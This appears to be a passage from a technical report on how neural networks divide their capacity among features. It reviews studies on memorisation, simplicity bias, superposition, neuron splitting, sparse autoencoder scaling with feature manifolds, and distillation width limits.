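The number of bits stored per parameter varies with the task and training method. Within one set-up, though, the amount stored grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and does not depend on how much computation the model does with them. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) trained models that pass their input through the same block of layers one, four or eight times. With 350 exposures per biography, all three versions stored the same number of bits.

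### Many more exposures

If capacity doubles between 100 and 1,000 exposures, it might keep rising with more exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters, assuming 100 passes through the data. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, point out that recall in the same study kept improving up to about 1,000 passes, so longer training might reduce the estimate.

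They trained one-layer models on facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", but with random pairings. For 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they looked for the smallest width at which a model could learn every fact, allowing up to 40,000 exposures and searching extensively for the best training settings. This width grew as the logarithm of the number of facts $N$. A statistical test rejected the alternatives they tried, including a power law.

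This is compatible with a constant number of bits per parameter, because most of the information must sit in the embedding table, which has a row of $m$ numbers for every entity and relation. If the width grows as $\log N$, the number of weights in the layer grows only as $(\log N)^2$. But $N$ random facts contain at least $N$ bits, even if each has only two possible answers, and for large $N$ so few weights can't hold that many bits at any fixed precision. Basareh and colleagues count the table separately, and in their experiments it gains rows as the number of facts grows. Their result shows that the layer can stay narrow, not that a fact takes fewer bits in total.

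They also tried unequal frequencies, with the number of copies of each fact in a training step following a power law. The width needed grew in much the same way as for equal frequencies. Every fact appeared at least once in every step, though, so even the rarest could appear up to 40,000 times during training. This suggests that rare facts need not take up more of a model if training continues long enough. In contrast, more frequent features still had more room in the activations after Guo and colleagues trained their autoencoders until the loss stopped falling.

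In the last set of experiments, some facts followed from others. Some relations are symmetric, so "A borders B" implies "B borders A", and some combine two others, as "grandparent" combines "parent" with itself. Models of a given width could memorise more facts of this kind than random pairings. Storing such a set takes less capacity than storing each fact separately, because a model that has learned the rule needs to store only some of the facts.

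## Experiments on how hard features are to compute

Applying a rule such as "a grandparent is a parent's parent" takes some computation, and features differ in how much they need. A network can copy a single input bit, but it has to combine four bits to determine whether an odd number of them are on. The harder feature can be much less prominent in the activations than the easy one, even though one might expect it to take up more of the network.

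### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on random 32-bit strings to report two features, which here are properties of the input that the researchers chose. The network had one output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of a single bit. The other was the parity of four different bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. The remaining 27 bits were noise.

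The two features were independent, and each was 1 on half of the inputs. The trained network output both with perfect accuracy on unseen inputs, so its behaviour did not favour either one.

The researchers then examined the last layer before the outputs. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the activation $h$ from the feature's value $x_i$, and measured how much of the activation's variance the prediction $\hat h(x_i)$ explains:

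$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(x_i)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A decoder instead predicts the feature from the activation, and it can do this perfectly even if the feature explains very little of the activation's variance.

In a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. For a feature that is on half the time, the explained variance is a quarter of the squared distance between the average activation with the feature on and the average with it off. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means the easy feature moved the activation about three times as far.

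The easy feature's lead grew during training. The network learned this feature almost at once, as expected, since a linear decoder could already read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. But the variance it explained kept increasing long afterwards, especially while the network was rapidly improving on the hard feature.

### Learning order and the many ways to compute parity

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the easy feature dominates only because the network learns it first. They trained a network on the hard feature alone until the network had fully learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance.

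The other candidate explanation is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two bits is on by checking that at least one is on but not both, or by checking whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first. These methods would use different intermediate quantities, which the activations may represent more strongly than the feature itself.

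To check this, the researchers replaced the parity in their regression with a label for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four bits. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these labels, so the regression captures every intermediate quantity that depends on those bits alone. By this measure, a large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. Closing the gap took both the new labels and the change in training order.

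A small hand-built layer shows how a feature can be perfectly readable and still explain almost none of the variance. Let $t$ be the number of the four bits that are on. Four neurons compute $t$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-3)$, and the output adds them up with weights 1, −2, 2 and −2:

| $t$ | Number of patterns | Values of the four neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
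| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 |

The output is exactly the parity, but the average activation is almost the same for odd and even inputs. The average of $t$, for example, is 2 in both cases. If a fifth neuron copies the easy bit, the hard feature, parity, occupies four of the five neurons and accounts for most of the activity. But by the usual measure, variance explained, parity accounts for only about 1% of the variance of the five neurons, while the easy feature accounts for about 10%. The 16 patterns explain the rest, about 90%.

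The trained networks need not have worked this way. If they had, counting the patterns would have closed the gap whatever the training order.

### Why variance is not capacity

Variance also depends on scale, which has little effect on the capacity measure $C_i$. Suppose two independent features, each active half the time, have perpendicular directions of lengths 3 and 1. The first explains 90% of the variance and the second 10%, but each has a whole dimension to itself. The next layer can read the second feature just as well by giving it a weight three times as large.

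The trained network relied on the hard feature even though it represented that feature faintly. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activation with the feature on and with it off, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector. They could flip the network's answer for either feature on every input without changing its answer for the other. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations, as one would expect if that feature spans a shorter distance in activation space.

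A feature can also account for a large share of the variance without the network using it. The final layer has two outputs, so they can depend on at most two directions of the last hidden layer. The 2025 follow-up points out that variation along the remaining dimensions, however large, has no effect on behaviour.

The variance in one layer also doesn't measure the neurons and weights used to compute a feature before that layer. Once computed, the parity is a single bit, like the easy feature. A complex feature can therefore need more computation than an easy one and still account for less of the variance.

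Several other things changed the share of variance in these experiments:

- A feature that was on in 10% of the training data explained less than an equally difficult one that was on in 50%. Some of this is arithmetic. With the same difference vector, the rarer feature would contribute only 36% as much variance, because $0.1 \times 0.9$ is 36% of $0.5 \times 0.5$.
- In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, features that the model reported earlier in its output sequence generally explained more variance. So did features with more possible values.
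- Deeper networks had larger gaps between easy and hard features, while width made little difference.

The preference for simple features isn't universal. With moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and the common training algorithm Adam, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature. Some image networks with connections that skip layers represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though they learned colour first. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a more realistic case, Fel and colleagues' study of a network trained on a large collection of photographs. Simpler features again tended to be learned earlier and to affect the network's decisions more, though complex features still contributed.

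Methods that look for features by variance can miss the hard ones. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which the activations varied most, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions. Squared error also penalizes a sparse autoencoder only slightly for leaving out a feature that explains little variance. Omitting one that explains 5% raises the unexplained share by at most about 5 percentage points. Lampinen and colleagues raise this as a likely bias but did not test it.

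The 2025 follow-up also describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result is encrypted too. This shows that a system could compute with a feature that no simple decoder can find in its activations. Such computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect simpler formats in trained networks.

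### When a complex feature is worth its bits

In the parity experiment, each feature had its own output, so the network had to learn both. But often several features predict the same label, and the network can learn just the simplest one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that description length determines which feature the network uses.

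Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ training examples when they already have the inputs. You first send a rule that predicts labels from a feature, then correct its mistakes. The expected number of bits is

$$L + N\,(H + D)$$

$L$ is the number of bits needed to specify the rule, and you pay it once. $H$ is the number of bits per label that no rule could save, and $D$ is the number of extra bits per label because this rule predicts worse than the best possible one. A simple rule has a small $L$, and an accurate one has a small $D$. If rule B is more complex than rule A but more accurate, B becomes cheaper once the number of examples exceeds

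$$N^* = \frac{L_B - L_A}{D_A - D_B}$$

Suppose the label is whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape always gives the right answer. Its colour gives the right answer 75% of the time, so sending a label using colour alone takes 0.811 bits. In this example, the colour rule also takes a fixed 50 bits and the shape rule a fixed 1,050, both of which are invented figures.

| Examples | Total bits with no rule | With the colour rule | With the shape rule |
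|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 1,050 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 861 | 1,050 |
| 1,233 | 1,233 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,163 | 1,050 |

Sending the labels as they are takes the fewest bits up to about 265 examples. The colour rule then takes the fewest up to 1,233 examples, and the shape rule above that. If the shape rule were harder to specify and took 2,050 bits, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 2,465 examples. If colour were right 90% of the time, the switch would come at about 2,130 even with the original rule lengths, because the colour rule would make fewer mistakes that take extra bits to correct.

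Marty and colleagues tested this on such images, using small networks with two hidden layers. To estimate $L$ for a feature, they shuffled all the other features so that only this one could predict the label. They then trained networks on more and more examples, using each network to encode the next block of labels. Early networks predict badly, so encoding labels with them takes more bits than it would after training has converged. The sum of these extra bits is the estimate of $L$. On this definition, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it.

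They compared the predicted switching point with the observed one in networks trained on datasets of different sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. Across all the configurations, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the switch happen earlier, as the formula predicts.

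Around the predicted switching point, however, real networks relied on both features, and the balance shifted gradually as the dataset grew. The theory compares rules that use separate sets of features, so it doesn't cover such mixtures. It does cover partly learned rules, such as one that recognises only the coarse outlines of digits. A feature therefore has a range of possible fixed description lengths, with more bits giving more accuracy.

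Another version of the task made shape the simpler option. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. They chose each digit's colour according to its final label, but used the opposite colours in half of the images. A "watermark", a pattern of pixels along the image's edge, indicated which colour scheme applied. Each scheme had up to 100 patterns, which a network had to memorise to use the watermark. With 50 patterns per scheme, networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark only when they had much more data. The more patterns there were, the more data networks needed before they switched.

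In that task, colour alone gives no information about the label, because each colour goes with each label equally often, and the watermark alone gives none either. Together they determine the label exactly, so the bits they save can be credited only to the pair, not to either feature.

The close match between prediction and observation is good evidence for the trade-off, but less direct evidence about description length in the weights, because Marty and colleagues did not count the bits in a trained network. They measured how quickly networks learn each feature alone, and those speeds predicted which feature wins when several are available. The fixed cost also depends as much on the learner as on the feature. They suggest that many complex features would have a lower fixed cost in a pretrained network, since it has already learned part of what it needs.

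### Absolute values on shared neurons

Researchers study how many neurons a feature needs by giving a network more functions to compute than it has neurons and observing what it does. Variance and bits don't measure the number of neurons needed.

An early example comes from Elhage and colleagues. They trained a network to output the absolute value $|x_i|$ of each of its sparse input features, which could be positive or negative. The obvious circuit uses two neurons per feature, since

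$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The network had fewer neurons than features. According to Shi and colleagues, when features were sparse, the trained network shared neurons between them, and the researchers could trace how several neurons jointly produced one output.

When two features share a neuron, one can raise the other's output. In one arrangement from the experiments, a different neuron lowers that output whenever this happens. If the unwanted contribution is $+0.5$ and the correction is $-1$, the total is $-0.5$, which a ReLU on the output turns into zero. This overcorrection does no harm when the other feature is absent. When both features are present, it makes the other feature's output too low, but sparse features are rarely present together.

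### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over whether the network in a later, larger experiment was sharing its neurons among features at all. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse input features. A natural baseline is a network that gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

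Their set-up had a complication. It stored the 100 features along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a connection carried the input past the neurons straight to the output. The network's target was $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, so this connection was meant to supply the $x_i$. But random directions overlap slightly, and the copy that arrived was $x - Mx$, where $M$ is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the features. To hit the target, the neurons had to supply

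$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

Bhagat and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, separated the two terms and varied the size of $M$. Without the mixing term, the advantage over the baseline vanished. As the entries of $M$ got larger, the advantage grew at first and peaked when they were around 0.03, which is also the typical overlap of random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A network trained with mixing and then fine-tuned without it lost its advantage too. The neurons' directions also lay mostly within the 50-dimensional subspace where $M$ has its largest eigenvalues. The network's advantage apparently came from fitting part of the mixing term, a linear function of the input that the baseline does not fit.

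Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single training runs and that the full mechanism remains unexplained. Even so, the test without mixing is strong evidence that the network was not sharing neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs. If it had been, removing an unrelated term from the target should not have eliminated the benefit.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the connection, so that the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, and made each feature active on 2% of inputs. When trained on squared error, the network again computed only 50 of the 100 features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. The baseline's fourth-power loss was 28 times as high as the trained network's. Letting the baseline add a constant to the outputs it does not compute only reduced this to 26 times.

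Other exponents above 2 spread a network's errors about as evenly as the fourth power did. Evenness was measured by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 per-feature errors by their mean, where lower is more even. With squared error the ratio was 0.999, about what it would be if half the errors were zero and the other half were equal. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046.

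The network represents each feature with a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that the feature switches on. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to the neurons in its codeword are around 0.34, and those to all other neurons are slightly negative, around −0.02. Two random codewords of this size share only about 0.6 neurons on average, so two active features usually interfere little. The output layer comes close to inverting the input weights.

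To test this description, they took the values that one feature produced on its neurons and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output then belonged to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords designed by hand did equally well as long as their overlaps were small and every neuron belonged to the same number of them, so it hardly matters which neurons a feature uses.

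The codewords resemble the random neuron sets in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, though that construction computes ANDs of on-or-off features. But trained networks don't always use small sets of neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs and found a fully dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

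### Why the loss function changes the price

The effect of the exponent follows from a short calculation. Take inputs on which a single feature is active with value 1. Suppose the network treats all 100 features alike, and the correct output comes out as $s$ instead of 1. Sharing 50 neurons equally gives each feature a capacity of one half. By the capacity formula, its squared leakage into the other 99 outputs then adds up to $s^2$. (Separate input and output weights can't reduce this, because the outputs for the 100 possible inputs of this kind form a matrix of rank at most 50.) The total squared error per feature is

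$$(1 - s)^2 + s^2$$

The lowest possible value is 1/2, at $s = 1/2$. Computing half the features and ignoring the others gives an error of 0 for one half and 1 for the other, so the average is also 1/2. With squared error, sharing neurons can therefore at best match this baseline on these inputs, and when several features are active, the shared neurons add further errors.

With the fourth power, the way the leakage is distributed matters too. If it is spread evenly over the 99 other outputs, the error per feature is

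$$(1 - s)^4 + \frac{s^4}{99}$$

The minimum is now about 0.0056, at $s \approx 0.82$, while the baseline's average is still 1/2. Many tiny errors add far less to the loss than one large error with the same total square. The trained network behaves similarly, with outputs about 0.81 times what they should be. The calculation predicts an 89-fold advantage over the baseline, rather than the observed 28-fold one, because it leaves out inputs with several active features and assumes perfectly even leakage.

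In this network, computing a ReLU function takes one neuron under squared error but not under fourth-power error, even though the functions, the data and the number of neurons are the same. The only difference is how heavily the training objective penalizes small errors compared with large ones.

The position of the ReLU probably matters as well. The toy autoencoder shares dimensions under ordinary squared error, but like the absolute-value network it has a ReLU on its outputs, which removes negative leakage. The 50-neuron network's outputs are plain weighted sums of the neurons, so leakage of either sign counts as error. Language models are trained on another objective, the log-probability of the next token, and they have many layers in which later neurons can remove small errors. We therefore can't tell from these small networks how much sharing a neuron hurts a language model's performance.

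### More neurons with the same number of weights

If features interfere because they share neurons, adding neurons should help even without adding weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), using a logical task with 32 input bits in eight groups of four. Each group counts as one feature, and the correct answer is yes if all four bits in at least one group are on.

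A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. The researchers then split each neuron into two, gave each new neuron half of the original's inputs, and continued training. Splitting duplicates the output weights, so they removed the smallest weights until the network had as many nonzero weights as before. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the four bits of each group together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. The original network received the same extra training.

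They explain the benefit of random splits by counting collisions. Two features collide in a neuron if it receives all eight of their inputs. When a neuron is randomly split in two, each new neuron has about a 1 in 256 chance of receiving all eight. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. Detecting one feature takes only four inputs, and a new neuron is much more likely to receive those four than all eight.

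With only eight original neurons, however, dividing each neuron's 32 inputs into random equal halves leaves about a 43% chance that no new neuron receives all four bits of a given group. With 32 original neurons, the chance would be about 3%. When no neuron receives all four bits, several have to detect the group together, which may be why random splitting brought only about half the improvement of the informed split.

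The gains were largest when neurons were scarce and shrank as the original network got wider. With eight neurons, they levelled off beyond about 16 groups. Kong and colleagues also found that the features' capacities rose after splitting, and that larger rises accompanied larger gains in accuracy. Part of the rise is to be expected, because splitting adds neurons and the total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons.

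Among networks with the same number of new neurons and nonzero weights, those with overlapping inputs generally did worse than those with separate inputs.

Similar gains appeared in image classification, where nobody knows the true features. On a task with 100 classes, a network of 32 neurons split four ways at random matched an unsplit network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Grouping the inputs by an estimate of which ones belong together did no better than random splitting, so the estimate had probably not found the right features. The gains held up much better when the number of classes grew along with the width than when only the width grew.

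Neurons and weights are therefore separate resources, and a feature can have too few of one even when the network has enough of the other. But fixing the number of nonzero weights doesn't fix the amount of information in the network, because the positions of the zeros also hold information. In the informed split, those positions encode which bits belong together, which is part of the solution. A random split encodes nothing about the task, so its ten-point gain is the cleaner measure of how much extra neurons help.

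## Counting features in trained models

So far, this report has considered only features that a researcher chose or could at least list. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model. Researchers can instead fit a sparse autoencoder to the activations and work with its latents, or leave features aside and measure how a model's behaviour changes with its width.

The researcher sets the number of latents before training, so that number isn't a count of features. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, so a good score doesn't show that the latents match features either. To learn about features from a dictionary, one needs to know which features a dictionary of a given size would contain.

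### How a dictionary divides its latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as an allocation problem, much like dividing a layer's capacity among features. A sparse autoencoder has $N$ latents, and $N_i$ of them go to feature $i$. If each latent responds to only one feature, and different features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the loss is a sum with one term per feature:

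$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(N_i), \qquad \sum_i N_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, and $L_i(N_i)$ is the average loss when it does, including the sparsity penalty. The losses add up because of the assumptions, one of which is that the features are all perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues assume this only for convenience, and it can't be true in a layer with superposition.

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or has the value 1. When a feature occurs, the loss is 1 if the feature has no latent, or $\lambda$ (the sparsity penalty) if it has one. More latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss further, so the best use of $N$ latents is one each for the $N$ most frequent features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss that more latents could still remove falls as $N^{-(\alpha - 1)}$. The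 loss falls with width in the same way in a toy autoencoder with weak superposition.

This is consistent with an earlier finding from Anthropic, which trained sparse autoencoders on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary generally had to be to contain a latent for it. If all features were of this simple kind, each would need one latent, and a larger dictionary would always contain proportionally more of them.

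### Latents that pile up on a curve

Some features have values that lie along a curve or surface in several dimensions, called a feature manifold. For example, the days of the week can lie on a circle. A few latents are enough to reconstruct the circle, but adding more can still lower the loss.

If the circle has radius 1, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, but a point halfway between two of them needs both at 0.71, so the penalty applies to a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents, the total at the halfway points is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Michaud and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on a circle and found that the loss fell slowly in this way as the number of latents grew into the dozens and each covered a shorter arc.

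Every latent on the circle is one fewer for a rare feature. To see how much this matters, suppose the loss on every feature falls as $N_i^{-\beta}$. The best allocation makes $N_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, and the outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is above or below $\alpha - 1$:

| | $\beta$ above $\alpha - 1$ | $\beta$ below $\alpha - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features with at least one latent | Grow as $N$ | Grow as $N^{(1+\beta)/\alpha}$ |
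| Loss | Falls as $N^{-(\alpha-1)}$ | Falls as $N^{-\beta}$ |

With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features. The loss follows a power law in both columns, so a smooth scaling curve doesn't show whether new latents correspond to new features.

A single curved feature can cause the problem. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold, all the others were on-or-off, and $\alpha$ was 1.5. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million of the latents represented the manifold.

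One can check this figure by balancing the two uses of a latent. At the optimum, one more latent on the manifold must save as much loss as one more on a new feature. If $D$ is the number of features found, this means

$$\beta\, N_1^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-1.5}$$

With $N_1$ close to 100 million and $\beta = 0.05$, $D$ is about 3 million. At this size, no other value of $\beta$ would make $D$ noticeably lower, so the simulation shows roughly the worst effect that one such feature can have.

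Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ this low, about 0.05, when they trained sparse autoencoders on points from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. The loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Real features probably vary in intensity, which corresponds to distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice.

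### Signs of piling up in real dictionaries

They looked for the problem in a real model using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They sorted the latents of two dictionaries by how often each one fires. Between the 100th and 10,000th latents, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000.

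If these were the frequencies of features, there would be no pile-up for any $\beta$, because a pile-up requires $\alpha$ above 1. But we can't conclude this from the frequencies of latents, because a common feature covered by a thousand latents would be counted as a thousand rarer ones, which also makes the curve shallower.

Michaud and colleagues also checked whether latents have neighbours that point in almost the same direction, as they should if many latents lie on one low-dimensional manifold. In the dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97. In the one they examined, each of these neighbours was dead, meaning that it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens.

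In the image network Inception-v1, a larger fraction of latents had very close neighbours, though these may be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues conclude that they don't know whether real dictionaries have the problem.

Later evidence shows that real dictionaries use more latents on a manifold than necessary to represent it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for days, colours, ages and temperatures lay along smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use this geometry.

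Bhalla and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders of five types and, for each manifold, added latents one at a time to see how many were needed to reconstruct it. The explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. They call this dilution, because the feature is spread over many partly redundant latents. On the manifold for calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

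A count of latents would therefore include one feature many times. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether the dictionaries miss rare features as a result. They found that latents on the same manifold need not point in similar directions, and that firing together was a better sign that latents share a manifold. This weakens the evidence from nearest neighbours, since a dictionary could use many latents on a manifold without any two being nearly parallel.

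Manifolds also affect how quickly reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries to fit the exponent of this decline in each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Gao and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.181 in one layer of GPT-4, which means that doubling the dictionary cuts the error by about 12%. In the Gemma models, the exponent varied from layer to layer and was low in the middle and final layers.

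The curvature of the activations accounted for 93% of this variation in the larger model. For layers left out of the fit, measures of the activations' shape also predicted the exponents better than depth did. In a separate experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds, the number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

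In these results, the exponent also depends on geometry, so one can't safely infer the distribution of feature frequencies from it. That inference would work if all features were on-or-off, because the exponent would then be $\alpha - 1$. The evidence is also limited, since most layers have dictionaries of only two sizes and the larger dictionaries had different training budgets. The analysis measures error for the whole layer and doesn't give the cost of individual features.

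### An effective number of features

Another approach is to weight latents by how much the network uses them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activation over many inputs. Let $q_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the total over all latents. The effective number of features is

$$E = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right)$$

which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give $E = 4$. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $E$ is about 2.6. Dividing $E$ by the number of neurons $m$ gives the number of effective features per neuron, and Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a value above 1.

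$E$ measures how evenly activity is spread over the latents. They describe it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but the example with unequal shares shows that this isn't literally true. Storing four features without interference takes four perpendicular directions, no matter how rarely three of them occur, which 2.6 neurons can't provide. A latent's share $q_i$ is also a share of the activity, not of the available room, so the method gives a total for a layer but doesn't measure how much room each feature takes up.

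To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy autoencoders that compress 20 features into five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. They calculated a reference value for each from its weights. Then they fitted a sparse autoencoder with 40 latents to the activations alone and calculated $E$ from that. The two values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure ranks networks correctly, but the correlation could be high even if the values themselves were wrong.

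The numbers also depend on the sparse autoencoder's settings. For a network of 64 neurons trained on parity tasks, $E$ levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty coefficient was at least 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.01, $E$ was still rising when the dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons. For one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, where about 21,000 latents were active, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

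The best support for an absolute reading comes from small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. The reversal model used 12 effective features and the sorting model used ten. The researchers then passed the reversal model's 45-dimensional activations through progressively narrower bottlenecks. Once the width fell to about the number of effective features, narrowing it further also lowered $E$, and the model eventually failed. In this case, $E$ agrees with a minimum width found by other means. These tasks probably use the same features on nearly every input, which would leave no sparsity to allow superposition.

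Following one network through training also avoids the question of absolute size. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53. On such tasks, networks often memorise the training examples first and generalise suddenly much later, a pattern known as grokking. $E$ dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. The researchers suggest that the network was replacing memorised answers with a compact rule. The drop fits that explanation, but we can't tell from $E$ what the network replaced.

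### What adversarial training does to the count

Bereska and colleagues also used the measure to test a prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition. This training teaches a network to handle adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make it fail. The prediction follows from a proposal by Elhage and colleagues that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes, because interference lets a disturbance to one feature affect others.

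On image tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased $E$ by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it reduced $E$ by as much as 60%. The effect also depended on the network's width. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight neurons lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features that help a network resist attacks if the network has spare capacity, and removes features if it doesn't. Several results don't fully match this conclusion. In some three-class tasks, for example, moderate adversarial training raised $E$ and stronger training lowered it.

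*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation for the cases where superposition falls. The experiments used toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and in one dataset 30 features had values up to 6 while the other 70 had values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the autoencoder drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

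Elimadi calls the weak features non-robust because a small disturbance can swamp them. But their values are also 30 times smaller, so dropping one adds 900 times less squared error to the loss. Any training pressure that made features harder to store would probably remove them first, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training drops them because they are non-robust. Elimadi also restricted the experiments to levels of sparsity at which adversarial training drops more features than ordinary training.

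The two studies are compatible, since an autoencoder with five features per dimension has too few dimensions to give each feature its own, but they measure different things. Elimadi's measure of superposition is the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors, divided by the width. It falls when a network drops features, but also when the network keeps them all and shortens their vectors.

### Making the model narrower

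If features need a certain amount of room, a model that is too narrow should perform worse in a measurable way. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, tested this with distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher was Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024. The five students all had its 24 layers but differed in width:

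| Width of student | Parameters | Final loss (nats per token) | Part attributed to missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 | 0.001 |

The losses in the third column are measured directly, without a sparse autoencoder. The values in the last column depend on one, and so does the result Sarkar and Deka emphasise, which is that a student with a width below about 1,065 must lose some of the teacher's features.

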